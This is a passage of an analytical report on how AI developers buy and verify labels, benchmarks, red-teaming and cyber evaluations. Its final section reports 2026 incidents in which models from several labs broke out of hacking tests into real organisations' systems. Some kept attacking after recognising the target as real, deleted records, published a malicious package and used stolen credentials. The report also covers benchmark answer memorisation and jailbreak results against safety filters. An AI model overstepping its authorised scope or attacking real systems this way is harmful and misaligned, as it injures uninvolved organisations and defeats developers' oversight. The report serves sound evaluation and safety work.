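The researchers selected questions that non-experts tended to get wrong, so the gap would be smaller on everyday questions. Checking can also be easier than answering. In *Knowing Before Saying* (2025), master's students in science and engineering used reference answers to judge whether a model had solved mathematics problems. They agreed with labels from the AI model GPT-4o mini on 91 to 95 per cent of 1,000 samples, though this measures agreement, not the students' accuracy. A developer can divide the work in a similar way by having a specialist write the reference answers and generalists compare the labels with them. Generalists are much less useful when no reference exists or when several good answers are possible.

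The scores in *GPQA* come from people working without AI assistants. OpenAI reported in 2024 that its o1 model had outscored experts with doctorates on a subset of the questions, so a generalist could now ask a model for help. But she has no way to notice a mistake that the model and the labeller both make.

In a guideline, Google told contractors who rate its Gemini models to grade answers on topics in which they had no background instead of skipping them, according to Digitpatrox's *Google’s contractors told to evaluate Gemini responses outside their expertise*, which cites TechCrunch. A developer that does this should keep those grades separate from the experts' grades so that it can later measure the difference.

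### Labellers who use AI

A developer that pays for human judgement may receive a chatbot's output instead. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid 44 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise medical abstracts (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). They trained a program to tell human summaries from ChatGPT's and ran it on the 46 summaries they received. It classified 33 to 46 per cent as AI-written, depending on how confident it had to be. It classified as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting, which suggests few false alarms.

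A larger follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), tested ways to prevent AI use on Prolific, a platform designed for research. It divided 720 workers into nine groups. Estimated AI use was 27.6 per cent among workers given no restrictions and 15.9 per cent among those told not to use AI and shown the text as an image. Asking workers afterwards revealed little, because only 11 of the 31 who showed the most reliable signs of AI use admitted it.

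Newer data show that suspected AI use among crowd workers can differ widely between platforms. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in mid-2025. They suspected 8 per cent of participants on Prolific and 83.7 per cent on Mechanical Turk of using AI, but could not confirm who had used it. The survey was about drones, so it doesn't give a rate for grading, but the difference suggests that a buyer should ask where its supplier recruits.

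The evidence on expert labellers comes from interviews and leaked documents. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) interviewed contractors on OpenAI projects, two of whom worked for Mercor. One said that in a group of thousands, "tons" of people had been caught using AI. Mercor said that its contracts ban the use of AI models and that it removes people when it confirms a breach. These accounts show that paying for experts doesn't stop labellers from using AI, but they can't show how common it is.

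Suppliers mostly look for visible signs of AI use. A document that Cox obtained tells reviewers to judge the overall pattern of a person's work and not to use AI detectors, because they are unreliable. Reviewers watch for repetitive wording, certain punctuation and very fast completion. According to HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a labeller called "Alice" told New Scientist that only the most careless people get caught, because a worker can tell a chatbot to avoid the usual signs. Another labeller, "Bob", had broken the rule himself before he was promoted to a job catching others.

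Speed may be a misleading sign of AI use. In the survey by Xu and Malkin, suspected AI users typically took about ten minutes and the others about six, although the difference could have been due to chance. Copying and pasting was a better clue. The researchers flagged people who copied text from the survey and pasted in text from elsewhere, or who pasted something for every open question. When they disabled pasting on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5 per cent of participants may still have used AI, and 29.4 per cent gave answers that were irrelevant or too short to be useful.

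The labelling firm usually holds these records of typing and pasting, so a developer that wants to examine them should ask for access in the contract. Regrading alone may not reveal AI use, because AI-written work can be good. In the follow-up by Veselovsky and colleagues, the suspected AI summaries kept more of the essential keywords than the human ones (40 against 31 per cent), but they were more alike. A developer that only wants good summaries might accept AI help with them, but one that pays three physicians for separate opinions gets only one if they all paste the same answer into the same chatbot.

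Some labellers deliberately give bad ratings. One contractor told Cox about either choosing answers at random or picking the worst one on purpose. The contractor doubted that this made much difference because hundreds of others were also rating. Hidden items should expose this quickly if the worst answer is obviously bad.

### AI systems that check labels

An AI model can also help the buyer by rereading every label in a batch at little cost, but whether this is better than a simpler method depends on the task. *When Do LLMs Actually Help?* (2026) compared GPT-4o mini with simple rules on data from online shops, using the F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that are correct. The model scored 0.948 at deciding whether two listings described the same product, while a rule that counted shared words scored 0.950. The model did better at finding products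 with the wrong brand, scoring 0.833 to the rule's 0.721, because it could use relationships between brands.

*Auto-Features* (2026) used an AI model to check people who labelled features in car adverts. The model relabelled all 5,440 records, and the researchers compared its labels with those of 44 annotators. They had planned to flag anyone who agreed poorly with both the model and other people, but too few records had labels from two people, so this rule flagged nobody. The researchers then used poor agreement with the model alone to identify two annotators, and removed them after reading every affected record and confirming that both had misunderstood the task. For example, one had linked the word "Alarm" to a power socket and a steering wheel.

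The model found two suspect annotators that the comparison between people had missed, and human reviewers confirmed them. The researchers replaced the two annotators' labels with the model's own, but this barely changed the data because it affected only 30 records. The replacement was bound to raise agreement between the data and the model, while agreement between people stayed the same.

A developer can also use AI to decide which labels its experts read. *Beyond Agreement* (2025) describes a project in which two experts reviewed only the labels that a group of AI models disagreed with. After the experts reconciled their differences, their agreement with each other rose from a kappa of 0.486 to 0.851. People who have just settled their disagreements will agree more, so the increase doesn't prove that the labels were right.

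This method can save a lot of expert time. Suppose 500 of 10,000 labels are wrong, and an AI checker flags 400 of them along with 950 correct ones. Experts who read these 1,350 labels find 400 errors, whereas a random sample of the same size would contain about 68. The AI agrees with the labeller on the other 100 errors, so no expert sees them. The developer should therefore have experts read a random sample of the labels that the AI approved, too. At least one person has to know the subject well enough to overrule both the labeller and the AI.

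### Tests on the trained model

Some developers test whether a batch of labels helps by training a model with and without it. This test works only if the people who judge the result didn't produce the labels. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* calls using the same people for both "perilous", because the model might score well only by learning their peculiarities. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired a second group of labellers who had produced none of the training data, but they came from the same suppliers as the first group and could still share some of its preferences.

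Small harms are also hard to detect in this way. A developer would need about 6,000 test questions for each of the two models to have an 80 per cent chance of noticing a fall in correct medical answers from 82 to 80 per cent. Fewer would be enough if both models answered the same questions, but someone with medical knowledge still has to write them.

### Who should study the model's errors

Error analysis means reading a model's failures and working out what they have in common. Developers learn which labels to buy by doing it, so a developer that outsources error analysis also outsources the first customer function, knowing the need. *Should I outsource annotation & labeling to a third party?* (hamel.dev) argues that this is usually a big mistake, because the people who see the failures are then not the people who can fix the product, and because outsiders lack unwritten knowledge of its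 users. It recommends that one internal expert make the final decision on quality, and says that reading 100 varied examples closely is more useful than reading thousands superficially.

The page gives this as practical advice and doesn't compare teams that outsourced error analysis with teams that kept it in house. The advice fits Cohen and Levinthal's account of knowledge that depends on a firm's own routines. But *GPQA* suggests that a product team without a doctor would misunderstand many medical failures, however well it knew its users. With a single final judge, everyone may also learn to follow her decisions, and agreement will then rise even where she is wrong.

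hamel.dev accepts outside experts if they work as the developer's own domain experts. AnkiHub, for example, hired fourth-year medical students to evaluate its system's medical content. This is close to ONR's idea of an embedded contractor. Translation and simple tasks, such as checking an email address, can go to a supplier once the developer has written the rules.

A developer can therefore buy the medical knowledge but should manage the review of failures itself. Its physicians, whether employees or embedded contractors, could read the failures with the engineers who train the model, so that the physicians can identify dangerous answers and the engineers can judge whether more grades would correct them. A consultancy's report could add failures both groups had missed, but the developer's staff would still have to read examples themselves to tell whether the consultancy had found the main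 problem.

### Employing labellers or buying from a supplier

Developers can also hire and manage the labellers themselves. In an early example of close management, OpenAI's researchers trained labellers for its work on summaries with detailed instructions, answered their questions and gave them feedback, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). On the comparisons used to measure agreement, researchers and labellers agreed 77 per cent of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other. The survey says OpenAI adopted this approach after earlier work found a mismatch between what researchers wanted and what labellers did. But the tasks changed along with the management, so the improvement may have had other causes.

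A developer can manage labellers directly without employing them. The InstructGPT labellers came through suppliers, but OpenAI's researchers tested them, trained them and answered their questions in a shared chat room. A physician working under this arrangement could ask questions directly of the people who would use her grades, unlike Katya at Mercor. When a supplier manages the labellers, the developer may never hear the questions that would reveal a fault in its guideline.

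Taking over this work requires a lot of staff. *Scalable multilingual PII annotation for responsible AI in LLMs* (2025) describes a project to label personal information in text. A quality team reviewed the work and scored each annotator, and managers above that team used the results to retrain annotators, remove them or give them more tasks. Annotators with language skills still needed training in legal, technical and financial subjects. A developer that employs labellers must build a similar organisation and find work for it between projects.

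A supplier offers speed and a large pool of recruits. According to bianet, Mercor claims to accept only 1 to 2 per cent of applicants, who first face a video interview with an AI avatar. Some applicants with doctorates said online that they could see no pattern in who got through. A developer can't tell from the acceptance rate whether the interview selects good physicians, but it can test the recruits with its own hidden items.

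Choosing experts also doesn't guarantee expert work. Scale AI's "Bulba Experts" programme was supposed to use specialists to train Google's AI systems. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors submitted large amounts of gibberish, false information and text from GPT models, according to internal documents that Inc. obtained and Futurism described. The documents cover submissions, some of which Scale may have removed before delivery.

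### Scale AI's customers after Meta's investment

In June 2025 Meta agreed to invest $14.3 billion in Scale AI for a 49 per cent stake and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Many of Scale's largest customers were Meta's rivals, which had shown Scale confidential data and unreleased products for its workers to label. They now feared that Meta would learn their plans. The deal unintentionally tested how much these developers depended on one supplier.

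Google, Scale's largest customer, spent about $150 million with the company in 2024, roughly 17 per cent of Scale's revenue, and planned to spend about $200 million in 2025. Reuters' *Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025) reports, citing unnamed sources, that within days of the Meta deal Google was talking to Scale's competitors and planning to leave. Google had been looking for additional suppliers for more than a year, and two sources said that labelling contracts made a quick exit possible. Microsoft and xAI were also pulling back.

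OpenAI's departure from Scale is weak evidence of how quickly a customer can react to a shock, because OpenAI said it had begun phasing Scale out long before Meta's investment (Johnivan, 2025, *OpenAI Begins ‘Phasing Out’ Scale AI, but It’s Not Because of Meta*). Just after the deal, OpenAI's finance chief said the company would keep working with Scale, but Fortune (2025) reported that it had already decided to reduce some of this work and that within a week it was phasing Scale out.

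Competitors said they had room for the work. Handshake's chief executive told Reuters that demand had tripled overnight, and Labelbox expected hundreds of millions of dollars in new revenue. Mercor's chief executive said that many developers now wanted in-house labellers to keep their data secure. All three companies stood to gain from the split, and Mercor sells a service that recruits such labellers. Scale survived the loss of customers. By May 2026 it had more than 1,300 employees and presented itself as a company that builds and deploys AI systems as well as labelling data, according to Axios' *Scale AI CEO Jason Droege pushes "reliability" reality* (2026).

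The case suggests that large developers can replace a labelling supplier quickly if they have already used others and their contracts let them leave. It is weaker evidence about small developers, which have less money to offer a new supplier, and about evaluation, where there are fewer firms to choose from. Customers that left Scale also couldn't take back what its staff had already learned about their products.

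A quick switch also doesn't show that the new labels were as good as the old ones. Google had planned to spend more with Scale in the year after the Bulba Experts problems, and it reportedly left because of Scale's new owner, not bad labels. To compare the suppliers' quality, a developer could give Scale and its replacement the same items for a few weeks and have its own experts grade both sets of labels without knowing which firm produced them. It could do this quickly only if it had kept its own copies of the guidelines, the hidden items and the records of past errors.

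## Audits and comparisons: tests and red-teaming supplied from outside

An evaluation is harder to check than a batch of labels. It may contain hundreds of tasks, each with its own scoring rule, and a faulty rule can give every model the same wrong mark. Since 2024, researchers have audited three well-known benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models) and found many faults in each, even though expert reviewers had approved all three.

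### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can repair real software. Each task comes from a problem that someone reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects and that a programmer later fixed. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix. It succeeds if its fix passes hidden tests, including some that the project's programmers wrote for the original fix.

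OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench to track how well its models could work autonomously, a risk covered by the Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. Its staff found that some of the benchmark's tasks were nearly impossible. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes one that required a warning worded exactly as the project's programmers had agreed in a discussion the model couldn't see.

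OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators organised 93 programmers to screen the benchmark's tasks. OpenAI's own engineers first labelled 50 tasks, which served as an entrance test for the reviewers. Three programmers then reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI discarded the 68.3 per cent in which at least one reviewer saw a serious fault. OpenAI chose 500 of the remaining tasks and named them SWE-bench Verified, which other developers adopted as a standard measure.

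In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) looked for faults that the screening had missed by inspecting 40 tasks that none of the five leading systems had solved. They judged 14 invalid and, from this, estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of the whole set was faulty.

That estimate was probably too low. By early 2026 the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models' limits or faults in the tasks were the cause. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they flagged. The reviewers found serious faults in at least 59.4 per cent of the tasks, or about 82.

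In 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. For example, one set of tests called a function by a particular name, so a correct solution failed if it used another name. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests covered work missing from the description. One programmer had fixed three problems at once, and the resulting task described only one of them but tested all three.

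The 82 faulty tasks make up 16 per cent of the set. Even if every other task was sound, a model that had never seen the answers could score little more than 84 per cent, and the best models were already close to that.

Some models had seen the answers to tasks in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. In one case, the model's written reasoning mentioned a requirement that the task description didn't state, along with the later software release that had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the benchmark. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

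The reviewers of 2024 could have been fairly careful and still have missed this many faults. If all 1,160 tasks they removed were faulty, and so were 16 per cent (about 88) of the 539 they passed, the screening caught 93 per cent of the faulty tasks. Three reviewers working independently would achieve this if each noticed 59 per cent. OpenAI thought it had removed some good tasks, so each reviewer probably noticed a smaller share. The later auditors could also treat a model's repeated failure on a task as a sign that the task was faulty, but no model in 2024 was good enough for that.

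### SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, built by the labelling company Scale AI. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) describes 1,865 harder problems from 41 software projects and reports that people verified every task. OpenAI had tested the new benchmark for leaked answers and found fewer than in SWE-bench Verified. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, also adopted it for a public dashboard, expecting "a clearer signal of advanced coding capabilities" (CAIS, *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*).

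OpenAI audited the tasks only after recommending them. In July 2026 it estimated that about 30 per cent of the 731 public tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, tests and models' attempts. In one review of the flagged tasks, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the surrounding code, then a researcher made the final judgement and marked 200 as broken. In a separate review, five engineers assessed each flagged task and formed an opinion before they saw the AI's analysis. They marked 249 as broken.

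The engineers chose tests that checked too little, and so could pass an incomplete solution, as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, against 4.1 per cent for the AI-assisted review. Neither group examined the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so the true share of broken tasks could be higher.

The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the tasks were broken, a model scoring 80.3 must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solved every sound task. Weak tests and copying could each explain some of these passes. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

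An outsider could find many of the same faults. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, audited the whole set and judged 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable. Its writer reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers but got no reply.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI built with more than 60 mathematicians. OpenAI commissioned the first 300 problems and owns them (Epoch AI, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*). Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that mathematicians had reviewed every problem. Second reviews of a random sample found errors in about 1 in 20 problems.

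In May 2026 Epoch announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the FrontierMath problems, and that people would check them (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*). The corrected version appeared on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 per cent of the original 350. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that all the models' scores rose but their ranking stayed much the same.

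If 42 per cent of the problems were already faulty in 2024, reviewers who found errors in 5 per cent caught only about one in eight of the faulty ones. The comparison is rough, because Epoch added problems after 2024 and may have counted errors differently. It illustrates how a second opinion can seem to confirm a benchmark's quality when both reviewers miss the same faults. A mathematician who follows the author's solution may accept a small slip that they would have caught by solving the problem from scratch and getting a different answer.

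OpenAI was better placed to check FrontierMath than other developers. It could see the solutions to 237 of the 290 problems in the three lower tiers and 28 of the 48 in the hardest tier, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Without this access, other developers had to trust Epoch's review.

Epoch keeps the remaining solutions secret so that it can test whether access gives OpenAI's models an advantage. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 per cent of the lower-tier problems open to OpenAI and 42 per cent of those held back. In the hardest tier, it solved 25 per cent of the problems open to OpenAI and 55 per cent of those held back. Neither difference was statistically significant.

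### Why the error rates differ

The percentages from the three audits describe different things:

| Benchmark | Builder | What the auditors reviewed closely | Faulty tasks | Share of the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI, from an existing benchmark | 138 tasks that o3 often failed | about 82 | at least 16% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Scale AI | 286 tasks flagged by a filter | 200 to 249 | 27–34% |
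| FrontierMath | Epoch AI, partly for OpenAI | the whole set, with AI help | 147 | 42% |

The 59.4 per cent figure for SWE-bench Verified applies only to tasks that the auditors already suspected. Tasks that models usually passed might have the opposite fault, tests that are too weak, which an audit of failures would not find. The auditors also defined faults differently. An error in a mathematics answer key makes the correct answer score zero, but engineers can disagree about whether a vague description makes a programming task unfair. The table therefore can't show which builder was the most careful.

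### What accepting an evaluation requires

In each case, developers had relied on the scores before anyone found most of the faults. To find them at delivery, a developer must know what the evaluation should measure. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, describes how evaluation builders start with an account of the risk and turn it into specific questions that a test can answer. A developer that doesn't know that account can't tell whether the questions fit the risk. For example, Brand and Denain found that experienced engineers could finish about 90 per cent of the SWE-bench Verified tasks in under an hour, and that nearly half of the tasks came from a single project. A high score is good evidence that a model can make small repairs to familiar software, but it is little evidence of whether the model could run a long project unsupervised.

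The developer must then check the tasks and the scoring. It could submit correct solutions written in several different ways, along with some plausible wrong ones, and see which pass. It could also review the tasks that strong models always fail and those that weak models unexpectedly pass. A model will look less capable than it is if the tests reject correct solutions, and more capable if they accept wrong ones.

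A developer that advertises its model's programming skill has good reason to look for tests that are too strict. It has less reason to do so when testing for dangerous capabilities, especially if it wants to release the model early, because a low score would show that it is safe to do so. Broken tasks in such a test could lead the developer to omit safeguards it needs.

Checking takes a lot of labour. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, five engineers reviewed each of 286 tasks. At an hour each, those 1,430 reviews would take one person working 37 hours a week about 39 weeks. A developer can buy most of those hours and use AI to choose the tasks that people read, but somebody has to teach the reviewers what counts as a fault and settle their disagreements. OpenAI found that the engineers' judgements overlapped with the AI-assisted review in 74 per cent of the fault categories that the AI-assisted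 review had flagged, so even careful reviewers described many faults differently.

Next, the developer's staff need to read the transcripts, which record each step the model took. A score can't show whether a model failed because the task was too hard or because its tools didn't work. Brand and Denain found that some models could not use the tools they were given. One of them, DeepSeek's R1-0528, solved 33 per cent of the tasks with Epoch's tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6 per cent with different tools. Transcripts can also reveal a remembered answer, a copied solution, or an attempt to leave the evaluation environment, as happened in several outside tests in 2026.

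Finally, someone has to decide what the score implies for the release. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four people who maintain the software projects behind SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 fixes written by AI models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. As a control, they reviewed 47 fixes by human programmers that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68 per cent. Even after METR adjusted for this strictness, about half of the AI fixes that had passed the automated tests were not good enough to accept. The models had only one attempt and no feedback, so better instructions might have helped them.

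A company that wants to replace programmers should discount the scores accordingly. A safety team should be more cautious about discounting them, because some fixes failed only on style or the project's coding standards, which don't matter to a criminal who just wants a working program. The same score can therefore overstate a model's usefulness at work and still be a fair measure of how much it could help an attacker. Only someone who knows what decision the score will inform can tell how to interpret it.

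METR also had the maintainers review 31 fixes that had failed the automated tests, covering 27 tasks. They found wrongly rejected fixes in only one task. This finding and OpenAI's audit can both be right, because OpenAI's engineers judged whether a correct solution could fail, while METR's maintainers judged whether a particular failed solution was correct. A model can write a bad fix for an unfair task. A developer that needs to correct a score should therefore review the failed answers as well as the tests.

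Thurnherr and colleagues add that evaluators may need extensive knowledge of how a test was built to interpret its results. A developer that buys an evaluation should ask the builders for records of what they tried, which tasks they dropped and why. Its own staff should also help build the test, since written records leave out much of what the builders learned.

### The steps of red-teaming

A developer can also outsource some steps of red-teaming and keep others in house. Suppose it wants to know whether criminals could use its chatbot for fraud. Someone has to choose which threats to test, such as fake invoices or messages that impersonate a relative, and recruit people who understand them. The recruits then attack the model. When an attack works, someone grades its severity and someone else changes the model or its filters. Testers attack again to check the fix, and someone decides when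 to stop testing.

Few studies directly compare different groups of red-teamers, but two sets of results from 2025 are relevant. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, many of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences for language models. For most of these defences, the inventors had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The team adapted its attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. It also ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who defeated every defence they faced.

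This is good evidence that inventors test their own defences too gently. It doesn't show that the attackers must come from another company, because a developer could form an internal team that had no part in building the defence. The defences were also research projects, which may have been tested less than commercial products.

Anthropic tested filters meant to stop its Claude model from helping to make weapons of mass destruction. In a bug bounty, a programme that pays people for the flaws they report, 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking a prototype. None found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on every forbidden question in the test. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a revised version to the public for a week, and 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four passed all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with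 a universal jailbreak.

The public may have had better attackers, but these results aren't enough to show it. By the rule of three, no success in 3,000 hours means only that the rate is probably below one per 1,000 hours, and a rate of one per 3,700 hours is well below that limit. Anthropic had also changed the filters between the tests, partly because the prototype refused too many harmless questions. To compare internal staff, hired experts, competitors and bounty hunters fairly, a developer would have to give them the same model version, goals and number of hours.

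### What outsiders and insiders each do better

Longpre argues for outside testing because AI systems have too many kinds of flaws for any one team to cover. Journalists, lawyers, doctors and ordinary users will try things that employees don't think of, and people outside the company are also the most independent. He doesn't measure how many flaws they find that employees would have missed. He wants outside testing to add to internal testing rather than replace it, because internal teams have expertise and deeper access to the model.

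Longpre also says that some outsiders who find flaws keep quiet because they don't know where to report them, some email a single company, and others post on social media. In April 2025, people who tested the security of ordinary software had legal protection and could earn rewards; Google alone had paid out $12 million the year before. Most AI flaws had no comparable system. Longpre proposes a standard form with the details needed to reproduce a flaw, and a way to send it to every developer whose model shares the flaw. A developer's internal team can't easily alert other developers this way, because it rarely has a reason to test their models.

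The opposing argument, that only insiders can grade and fix what testers find, is convincing for fixing. Only the developer can retrain the model or change its filters, and only its engineers can tell whether a change will make the chatbot refuse harmless questions. If nobody inside the company can act on a report, the report may be as useless as the LessWrong writer's message about SWE-bench Pro.

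The argument is weaker for grading flaws. Employees know how many people use a feature and which other safeguards an attacker would still have to pass, but they may not know whether a chatbot's advice on fraud would help an experienced criminal, or whether an answer about chemistry is actually dangerous or only sounds dangerous. Outside experts could grade the potential harm, and employees could then judge how likely it is in the product. The developer also has a reason to grade flaws as minor when a serious grade would delay the release, which is a reason to record the experts' grades separately.

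| Step | What outsiders can add | What the developer must keep |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing threats | Uses and languages that employees overlook | Knowledge of the product and the planned release |
| Recruiting | Access to rare specialists | The ability to tell whether they are skilled |
| Attacking | Variety, scale and no attachment to the defence | Tests that need deep access to the model |
| Grading severity | Expert judgement of the harm | Knowledge of users and other safeguards |
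| Fixing | Suggestions | The work itself |
| Retesting | New attacks on the repaired model | A check that the fix has not damaged other functions |
| Stopping | An estimate of the flaws still undiscovered | Responsibility for the decision to release |

Developers need outsiders to retest fixes, because an engineer who repeats the reported attack learns only that this version of it no longer works. A tester who had no part in the fix is more likely to try a variation. The original tester should also check the repair, because she knows which part of the attack mattered.

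Outside testers can also help the developer decide when to stop testing. Suppose an internal team finds 40 flaws and an outside team, working separately, finds 30, including 12 that the internal team also found. The internal team has then found 40 per cent of the flaws the outside team found. If it found the same share of all flaws, there are about 100 in total (40 ÷ 0.4). The two teams together have found 58, so about 42 remain undiscovered. Ecologists use this method to estimate the size of animal populations.

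The method works only if the teams search independently and every flaw is equally easy to find. If both teams concentrate on well-known attacks, they will find many of the same flaws, and the estimate of what remains will be too low. Engineers who know what causes a flaw must also decide which reports describe the same one. Finally, 42 undiscovered flaws may be acceptable if they only produce rude answers, but not if even one would help someone make a weapon.

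## Case reports: the 2026 cyber evaluations that reached real systems

A fault in an evaluation environment can harm people who have nothing to do with the test, as well as giving the developer a wrong score as a faulty benchmark task does. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' computers during hacking tests that all four developers had bought from Irregular. Neither the developers nor Irregular noticed until late July.

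### Closed tests with an open network

In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Irregular designed one exercise to test whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the model received the fictional company's name and the internal addresses of its machines. Anthropic told its model that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the machines could reach the live internet.

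Irregular had invented the simulated company's name and checked that no real company or website used it, but it missed a little-known domain that did. In four runs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one online, and attacked it instead. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the model extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, the model eventually identified the company as real in its written reasoning but continued the attack. Anthropic added in September that the model had also deleted records.

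Two more of Anthropic's models attacked real systems in other exercises. Claude Mythos 5 found setup instructions in the simulated network that told employees to install a software package that didn't exist. It wrote a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to enter its database. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after its reasoning identified the machine as real and not part of the exercise.

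Anthropic found a fourth case in August. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally disabled its target in January by giving it a duplicate network address, which made the task impossible. The model tried to quit eight times but had no working way to do so, and it later broke into an outsider's machine.

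### When the developers learned of the breaches

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from one of its own test environments. Anthropic then began searching its records for similar incidents on 23 July and stopped its cyber evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents, involving six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. It notified Irregular and the three affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the attacks.

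OpenAI says it learned of its case from Irregular, which reported it on 29 July. One of OpenAI's models had attacked a real website that had the same name as its intended target, then used credentials it found there to operate the site. According to the Reuters reporters Pardesi and Dey, Meta disclosed a similar breach on 5 August but did not say when it had learned of it. Google did not confirm until September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. Irregular said it had told the developers concerned in late July, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026).

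| Developer | How it learned | When it learned | When it disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own review of old transcripts | 23–24 July; fourth case in August | 30 July; fourth case on 9 September |
| OpenAI | From Irregular | 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | From Irregular, by Irregular's account | Late July | 5 August |
| Google | From Irregular, by Irregular's account | Late July | 18 September |

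Constantin's article says that Irregular informed all four developers, whereas Anthropic says that it informed Irregular. They could both be right if Irregular's statement referred only to the other three developers. Anthropic's version also fits the dates, since Irregular contacted OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic. If Anthropic is right, Irregular learned from a customer about a fault that had been in its own environment for at least three months.

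Irregular attributes the problem to a single scenario, but Anthropic describes a different scenario in each of its first three cases. "One issue" could still be a fair description if the same network setting was wrong in all three. But a customer who took it to mean one scenario and checked only its runs of the exercise with the duplicated name could miss breaches in the others. Irregular focuses on that exercise in its account and doesn't discuss the malicious package.

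OpenAI blames the open network on a misconfiguration, while Anthropic blames both a misconfiguration and a misunderstanding with Irregular. Irregular says the access was unintended in these tests, though it considers controlled internet access essential to some realistic tests. A better specification would help prevent a misunderstanding, but catching a misconfiguration would require a better check of the machines. Irregular has not explained who opened the connection or why.

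It says that it typically runs at least thousands of simulations on several models before a release and delivers the results in 48 to 72 hours. It also says that the breaches occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's six runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, are consistent with this. But a low rate gives little protection when the number of runs is large. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a contractor that runs 10,000 simulations has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one breach.

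Journalists have criticised Irregular for saying too little. On 7 August, it declined to tell Martin whether the problem had affected other clients (*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, 2026). Irregular later said that it had already told Google about the problem by then, and that it timed its report to follow its customers' announcements out of respect for their processes. A contractor can reasonably keep a client's name confidential, but Irregular could have confirmed that there was another case without naming Google. Martin also points out that Irregular denied any "sophisticated cyber action", although Anthropic had described the "extensive lengths" to which its model went to publish the package.

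### Which customer functions failed

The misunderstanding over internet access was a specification failure. Anthropic wrote instructions for an environment without internet access, but Irregular supplied one that had it. Either the two companies had no shared document stating what the network should allow, or nobody checked the machines against it. The prompts also did not specify which systems the model could attack.

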